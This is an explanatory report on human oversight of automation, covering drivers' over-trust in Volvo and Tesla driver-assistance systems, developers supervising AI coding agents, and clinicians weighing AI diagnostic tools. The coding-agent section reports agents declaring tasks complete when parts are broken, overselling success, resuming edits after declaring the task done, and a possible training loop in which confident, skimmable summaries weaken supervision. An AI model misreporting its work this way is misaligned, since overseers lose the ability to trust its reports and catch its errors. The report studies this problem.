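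Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from how drivers respond to an approaching object. A driver brakes or steers once the object's image is growing fast enough in their view. A driver who expects the car to act lets the image grow for longer before deciding that the car won't. In a simulator study that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, drivers whose adaptive cruise control had silently failed braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

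High trust alone does not explain who crashed, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those 25 tended to look surprised sooner than the 21 who crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Attention earlier in the drive may also have mattered. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the full half hour for 54 of the drivers and linked crashing to looking at the road less, keeping the gaze fixed on a narrow area, and responding slowly to the reminders. Looking at the road less was the most common of these habits, and Pipkorn and colleagues report it in 70% of those who crashed.

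Belief and attention are hard to separate because each can affect the other. A driver who thinks the car can cope has less reason to watch the road, and watching less gives them fewer chances to notice that the car is not coping. The trust ratings may also be unreliable because participants gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit an obstacle may say they trusted the car because that explains what happened. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association.

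The test track may also have made crashing more likely. Participants knew they were in a study, two researchers sat in the back seat, and there was no other traffic. The inflatable car did not look real, and some participants said hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five manual readers who crashed said they had actively decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. The 28% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often drivers would crash on a public road, but the experiment shows that people can watch a hazard approach and still rely on the car to avoid it.

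Russell and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a track in Virginia. When a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slower one, several attentive drivers did not brake, and explained that they wanted to "see what the car would do". According to Leveson, operators learn the limits of a system through this kind of experiment. Waiting did no harm here because the car's adaptive cruise control could slow it for the vehicle ahead, but the Volvo drivers who waited had only three seconds to find out that they were wrong.

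Drivers in simulators also tend to act later when the car is driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared responses to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. With the automation on, drivers began to brake or steer significantly later than in manual driving and were closer to a collision when they did. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed.

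### Autopilot crashes on public roads

The first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked before the car hit a lorry crossing the road. In *Driver error or designer error*, Banks, Plant and Stanton reconstructed the journey from official reports. Autopilot had been on for about 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It had given seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a sound.

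NHTSA at first blamed the crash on human error and suggested that the driver had been distracted for an extended period. Banks and colleagues reply that this does not explain why he felt able to hand over control. He had driven the car for about nine months, and publicly available videos showed him testing what Autopilot could do. They argue that a system that works 99.9% of the time makes it harder for a driver to form an accurate mental model of its limits. That may well have happened here, but the driver died, so nobody could ask him what he had expected.

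NHTSA later investigated Autopilot on a much larger scale, in a case numbered EA22002 that covered about two million cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the case, describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or there was too little data. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

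- **Frontal collisions (211):** the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- **Loss of grip (145):** the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface.
- **Accidental override (111):** the driver's steering switched off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, and the car then left the road.

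In the third group, drivers may have been wrong about what the car was doing at that moment. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA says drivers may have done this without knowing it. This mistake is mode confusion, as in Rushby's autopilot example, and it seems easy to make. A driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described switching Autopilot off by accident while trying to show that their hands were on the wheel.

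For the frontal collisions, NHTSA estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In the 109 cases with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish how the driver responded, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

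NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It blamed the gap on a design in which Autopilot did much of the driving but had weak controls for keeping drivers engaged. The drivers who crashed had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off Autosteer when the driver persisted, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically.

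The investigation therefore supports inattention as an explanation as well as false expectations. Videos and data logs can show that a driver braked late, but a driver who saw the lorry and waited for the car to brake may leave the same record as one who was reading a phone. Victor and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they filmed their participants' eyes and interviewed them afterwards. Because NHTSA's sample includes only crashes, it also cannot show how many drivers expected too much of Autopilot but took over in time.

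### After the recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA closed EA22002 the following April and on the same day opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the fix and notes that part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had the fix, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Victor and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that better warnings are enough, because their reminders got drivers to watch the road, but more than a quarter still crashed.

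Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States in January 2026, Electrek reported, but it still sells Full Self-Driving, which also needs a driver to supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that broke traffic laws with the system on, such as by running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles. A driver who has watched the car stop at hundreds of red lights has good reason to expect it to stop at the next one, and may not be ready to brake if it doesn't.

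It can be hard to determine who is responsible for a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the car had been using an automated driving feature and that NHTSA was investigating. The authorities then charged the driver with manslaughter, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

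Another NHTSA investigation concerns Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. It began in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Electrek reported that it covered nine incidents by March 2026, when NHTSA moved it to a more advanced stage. According to Transport Topics, NHTSA is concerned that the system may not detect when its cameras' view is poor, and so may not warn the driver. Without a warning, a driver has little reason to expect the car to perform worse than it does in clear weather.

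## People supervising AI agents with too little usable feedback

Someone supervising an AI agent often can't watch its work directly, as a driver supervising a car can through the windscreen, because most of what they know about that work reaches them through the agent's own software. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run commands or edit files, and takes many steps without separate instructions for each one. Programmers adopted agents early, so most of the evidence comes from them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

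These overseers may start with an accurate process model and still lose track of the process because feedback is missing, late or more than anyone can read.

### From the agent's action to the person's decision

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout. The agent reads files, runs commands, changes the code and tests it. Information about this work passes through several stages before it reaches the developer, and some of it can be lost at each stage.

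Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the finished work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The developers wrote about 229,000 prompts, and the agents made 2 million tool calls, or about nine per prompt. More than 45% of those calls were commands. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, but a developer who reviews only the finished code can miss both.

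A log can record such actions, but it helps only if someone reads it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, just 20% of the 203 developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

More of the developers, 56%, said they inspected the code changes an agent had made. Developers also see the short summary an agent writes when it stops, but that summary can be wrong. In the same survey, 41% said agents often reported a task complete when parts of it were missing or broken. An analysis that Baumann and colleagues cite found that agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions. The two figures may be compatible, since someone who runs ten sessions a day would see an oversold result about once a week and might well call that often.

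The agent may also request permission while it works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review, compares how tools do this. Some request approval for each action, and others for a whole plan. OpenAI's Codex interrupts only when an operation would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do little harm. Fewer requests save the user time but also give them fewer chances to learn what the agent is doing.

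Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to delete a folder named "build". Such folders usually hold files that the computer can generate again, so the command is probably harmless. The developer can't be sure without knowing whether anyone has put something else in the folder, and the prompt may show only the command. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) notes that what an agent executes can also differ from what a human approved, and cites tests in which agents resumed editing after declaring the task done.

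Other feedback comes too late to affect the approval. The typical turn in *SWE-chat*, from the user's prompt to the agent's next stop, lasted about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Damage to the code can take much longer to show. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, a trend nobody could have seen in any single change.

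### No better than the measuring channel

Greater care cannot make up for all of these losses because, by Leveson's principle, no control system performs better than its measuring channel. If two states of the process produce the same reading, the controller has to treat them alike, even if one calls for approval and the other for rejection.

The good regulator theorem doesn't address insufficient feedback, because its regulator responds to the true state. A real overseer can choose actions based only on readings, and a channel g determines which reading each state produces. If states s₁ and s₂ produce the same reading, so that g(s₁) = g(s₂), the overseer has no basis for acting differently in them.

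Suppose the developer receives the message "Fixed, all tests pass" after each of 100 tasks, and 90 of the fixes are sound. With only the message to go on, the developer can accept every fix and let through 10 bad ones, or reject every fix and lose 90 good ones. Reading the message more carefully doesn't help, because it is the same for good and bad fixes. The developer needs other evidence, such as the result of trying the checkout.

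Test results also give limited feedback, because a test covers only what its author thought to check. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked on real software tasks. Its solutions passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR reviewed a subset by hand and found none that the maintainers could have used without changes. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a developer who sees only a passed test still can't tell a good solution from one with faults the test doesn't check for.

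A summary made from a log can't contain more information about the agent's work than the log did, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. The developer may still learn more from the summary, because what they learn also depends on how much they can read and absorb. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. The designer of a summary, like the designer of a control-room display, therefore has to decide what to leave out before knowing what will matter.

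### How people judge an AI system's answers

A language model assigns a probability to the answer it gives, and that probability tends to be higher when the answer is right. People rarely see this useful feedback. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability with how confident people were in the answers they read. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, with the model's usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

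The researchers then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is, in effect, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but participants' confidence scored only 59% or 60%, so much of the information in the models' internal confidence was not reaching participants.

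Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But this doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong, which an overseer must be able to do to learn an error boundary.

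In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", but the difference was not reliable. A longer report from an agent may likewise reassure its overseer without improving the overseer's process model.

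Participants judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. They did not choose better answers themselves, probably because few of them knew the subjects. A developer who sees an honest "not sure" has more options, such as running the program to check. The experiments used older models and did not involve agents, but Baumann and colleagues report that coding agents still rarely signal uncertainty. In their data, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

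### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people become worse at overseeing agents the more they do it. Someone using an agent has to judge its steps, foresee their consequences and follow a plan that may change, all while finishing their own task. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, people who hand over their work get less practice at it and lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: as a system does more, its operator becomes less prepared to step in on the rare occasions when it needs help.

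Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead the systems to produce more of them, which may make later approvals even more careless. The controlled process, here the AI system, would then be degrading the feedback its supervisors rely on.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the agent is working. They are arguing a position, and much of their evidence comes from studies of other kinds of automation. Data on coding agents can test part of their argument more directly.

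### How often people approve without checking

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands were bad. In an experiment described in the same post, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

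The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, the drop during the session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

A mistaken inference could also cause the same drop. Someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect another, as the Volvo drivers did after half an hour without an error. But 50 commands are too small a sample to rule out a rare danger. If one command in 20 were dangerous, 50 in a row would still be harmless about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

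Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully do not necessarily check their agents' actions carefully. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to check actions less and did not use more safeguards to compensate.

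Developers who knew about the risks did not check agents' actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, but they suggest that believing agents are dangerous in general does not make people examine particular commands.

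None of these data measure whether overseers lose their skills over months or years. Researchers could study this in Claude Code users, who spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

### Why experienced users might approve less

A person may also stop checking every action because they have learned which ones need checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Hedwig* (2026) similarly notes that developers often discover how much oversight they want only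 after working with an agent for some time.

Other figures fit this interpretation. In *SWE-chat*, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, and they did so about as often when the agent was writing nearly all the code. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its permission prompts. People can compare a plan with what they wanted, which is harder to do with an isolated command.

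The rise in interruptions has simpler explanations too. When no prompt pauses the agent, users have to interrupt it to stop it. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Anthropic found that users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The usage data don't show whether experienced users are better at catching dangerous actions.

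Experience probably helps most with faults that users can see. An agent that has misunderstood a task soon produces something visibly wrong, so its user learns when to expect this. A security flaw may give no sign. In *SWE-chat*, commits (saved sets of changes) introduced 0.47 detectable security flaws per 1,000 lines when agents had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways. But users pushed back on the agents' work as often in those mostly agent-written sessions as in others, and the flaws still ended up in the commits.

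### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, in which the overseer gathers evidence until it justifies stepping in. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on their screens, but most of them either did not notice it or did not act on it. The developer who approves the deletion of the "build" folder may never have had the necessary information. More detail in the prompt could help that developer, but it might only give the testers more text to skim.

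Gaube and colleagues apply their scheme to air traffic control, where AI systems predict the paths of aircraft, warn of conflicts and recommend changes of course. They divide the oversight into three layers:

- **Real-time:** controllers compare the AI's output with radar, flight strips (the slips that record each flight) and reports from ground staff. They can override or adjust a recommendation, check with a pilot or turn a function off. Supervisors watch several sectors of airspace and can split one that becomes too busy.
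- **Systemic:** engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns of error. They use logs of intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted path, to find out why a prediction was wrong.
- **Compliance:** auditors and safety staff check the system against regulations, using replays of incidents and logs that nobody can alter.

Radar soon shows air traffic controllers whether a predicted path was right, so they have feedback that does not depend on the AI's account of itself. A developer with a coding agent often does the real-time oversight alone, alongside their own job, and may have no one in the other two layers. Gaube and colleagues describe how oversight of air traffic control could work, but they did not measure how many errors controllers catch. They also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

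An organisation can test its overseers by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. They also suggest giving the agents test tasks, though evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test) could distort the results.

Overseers also have to decide where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had marked students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the mistakes that the system's weaknesses made likely, although the researchers did not report which approach caught more errors. This required knowing those weaknesses, and participants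 asked for an interface that showed more about the system's abilities and how it reached its decisions.

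## Clinicians who misjudge when an AI tool is wrong

A radiologist often can't test an AI tool's reading of an X-ray the way a developer can usually check a coding agent's report by running the program. The radiologist has to weigh the tool's opinion against their own, and doing that well requires knowing when the tool tends to be wrong and how much of its evidence they have already seen. Clinicians who misjudge either of these show the third flaw on Leveson's list, which is receiving information but updating their process model wrongly.

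### Why a tool's errors are hard to learn

Clinicians seldom see the outcome of a decision immediately, unlike the players of Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, who always did. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that many chest conditions have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. Where a good test exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect of having the condition, so they are more likely to discover a tool's false alarms than its misses.

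Clinicians learn of other outcomes late. Doctors call a breast cancer an interval cancer if it is found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight such patients, whose diagnoses would be spread over the next two years. Most of these cases would teach the radiologist little. Earlier studies cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only 20–30% of interval cancers. That leaves about two cases a year in which the radiologist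 and the tool both missed visible signs, and the radiologist may never hear about either case.

People who know little about a tool may use their own judgement to guess what it will do. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* reports that, with the help of explanations, radiologists correctly predicted whether an AI tool would diagnose a collapsed lung in six of eight trials on average. The 2021 study also cites earlier evidence that non-experts expect an AI system to agree with them unless someone shows them otherwise. A clinician who expects this can't foresee the tool's mistakes in cases they would judge correctly themselves.

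### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that one in ten patients with certain symptoms has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A clinician finds a patient's X-ray suspicious, which multiplies the odds by 4. They are now 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. An AI tool then flags the same X-ray. Its flags are six times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it, so the clinician multiplies the odds by 6:

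1/9 × 4 × 6 = 24/9, or a probability of 73%.

This is correct only if the clinician's finding and the tool's flag are independent, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. They probably aren't independent, because both come from the same image. A harmless shadow that worries the clinician may also set off the tool. Suppose that the flag adds only a factor of 1.5 once the clinician has found the X-ray suspicious:

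1/9 × 4 × 1.5 = 6/9, or a probability of 40%.

If the clinician treats patients whose probability of disease is above 50%, the first calculation leads to treatment and the second does not. A group of 1,000 patients shows how the same tool can produce both factors:

| Patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clinician suspicious | 60 | 135 | 31% |
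| Tool flags | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Clinician suspicious and tool flags | 54 | 81 | 40% |

Across the whole group, the tool flags 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, which gives the factor of 6. But among the patients the clinician already suspects, it flags 90% of those with the disease (54 of 60) and 60% of those without it (81 of 135), which gives a factor of 1.5. The last two rows have the same share because, in this example, the tool has already picked up whatever the clinician saw, so the clinician's suspicion adds nothing to a flag.

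A clinician could make this mistake even while knowing the tool's exact accuracy, because a figure for all patients gives only the factor of 6. To discover the overlap, the clinician would have to compare their own first impressions with the tool's flags and the eventual outcomes. Among ten patients whom both suspected, about four would have the disease, but the clinician would expect seven. With only ten cases, chance could hide that difference, and the clinician may have to wait a long time to learn even that many outcomes.

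Extra information can't make decisions worse on average for someone who combines it correctly with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that when people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's, even an informative tool can make their decisions worse on average.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested how radiologists combine the two kinds of evidence by having 227 of them read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray with an AI system's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. There was often no definitive test result, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

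The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the system's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the system did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The flat average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when the system was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates:

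log(final odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The AI's factor is the number by which its prediction multiplies the odds. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and use a factor that allowed for the overlap. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also used the factor that ignores the overlap, which treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

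These two errors can partly cancel, but only when the tool's evidence overlaps by about the right amount with what the clinician already knows. With the estimated weights, the clinician in the example above would end up at about 44%, close to the correct 40%. If the tool's evidence were entirely new, the clinician would still end up at 44%, but the correct answer would be 73%, and the clinician would fail to treat a patient who needed it.

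Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that from the same X-ray a radiologist estimates a 60% probability and the AI estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But since it is based on the same image and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, it may be a reason to lower the 60%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in about 22% of the assessments, the AI's prediction supported raising the estimate when taken alone but lowering it when combined with the radiologist's own reading, or the reverse. In those cases, seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate.

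The researchers gave the radiologists the tool's accuracy figures, told them that it used only the X-ray, and showed them its output for 50 example patients. About 60% of the radiologists had worked with AI tools before. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from false beliefs about the tool. A radiologist who thought the AI was inaccurate would also give it little weight, but only 16% said afterwards that they thought so. The experiment did not follow anyone through months of work with the tool, so it can't show how much clinical experience with it would help.

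Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023, and later work mostly supports it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares its own experiment with the radiologists' data and also finds that people give AI predictions too little weight, relying on their first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Clinicians therefore need a sound estimate of their own reliability as well as the tool's.

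*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that people who count evidence twice sometimes make better decisions if they trust a tool less than its accuracy warrants. For such a clinician, lower trust limits the damage when the tool is weak enough to make decisions worse, but it wastes useful evidence when the tool has information the clinician lacks.

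### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Other experiments test only what happens when a tool is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

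| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest, much as half an hour of faultless driving did for the Volvo drivers.

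AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a more recent study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers read a set of mammography cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool marking suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' typical detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

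Readers did better with the tool, however, on healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked. They correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time, compared with 21% without the tool. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have done worse on these cases too. They may have believed that it marks too much but misses little, so they could dismiss a mark but took the absence of one as good evidence of health. The tool also scored each mark, and a low score may have reassured them.

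Chen's team tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47). This drop is small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in detection, so the readers seem to have looked at these images almost as much as before but reached a different conclusion. The study had only ten readers, and two thirds of its test cases were cancers, so it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary screening.

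Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists relied on AI too little, while these two studies found that readers made errors by following it. These findings can both be true, because someone may give a tool too little weight overall and still give it too much when it is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter, since a radiologist can adopt a suggested rating as it is but still has to turn a probability into a decision.

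### Doctors who had training in AI

A language model's advice usually comes with reasons, which could make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

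Three doctors who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

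The second group received flawed advice on only three of the six cases. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the other three, they must have scored about 28 points lower than the first group on each case with flawed advice. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because every doctor could see some AI advice, the trial doesn't show whether those given flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

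The doctors' training covered errors in general, but they needed to know whether a particular recommendation was wrong. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap among developers, who could know of the dangers of agents and still approve actions without close review. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably tell whether its influence was helpful or harmful. Someone who can't make a diagnosis alone has few ways to check the AI's. Qazi and colleagues have since run a second trial that tested cues about the AI's accuracy, with better results.

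### A hospital's model of a tool it bought

One clinician may never see enough cases to learn a tool's errors, but a hospital can pool the cases of all its patients. The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, is an example of why hospitals should do this. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic's software calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when it rose.

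Hospitals deciding whether to use Epic's sepsis model had the company's own estimates, which gave a 76% to 83% chance that a patient with sepsis would score higher than a patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 63%. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so an alert was a much weaker signal than staff might expect from an alarm.

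Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures therefore had a false model of the tool, and using it would not necessarily have corrected them. Nurses and doctors soon notice false alarms, but nothing appears on the screen when the software misses a patient. They could conclude that the tool was oversensitive but otherwise safe, when it was also missing most cases. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the tool as a hospital should before using it.

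The Epic model also relied on some of the same evidence as the clinicians. The original version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did little better than guessing when only scores from before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion were counted. A doctor who took a rising score as a second opinion could have been seeing the effect of their own antibiotic order.

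In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. The new version used different data and a different definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but two hospitals with the same product may then have tools that make different errors, so a study of one hospital's version is only a rough guide to another's.

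### How the Swedish trial divided the work

AI can improve clinicians' results despite these problems. The strongest evidence is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading of every mammogram by two radiologists (Gommers et al.).

In the AI group, the Transpara software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that these marks were hidden at first and that radiologists were instructed to switch them on only at the end of their reading. The radiologists were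 also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from rates) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
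| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

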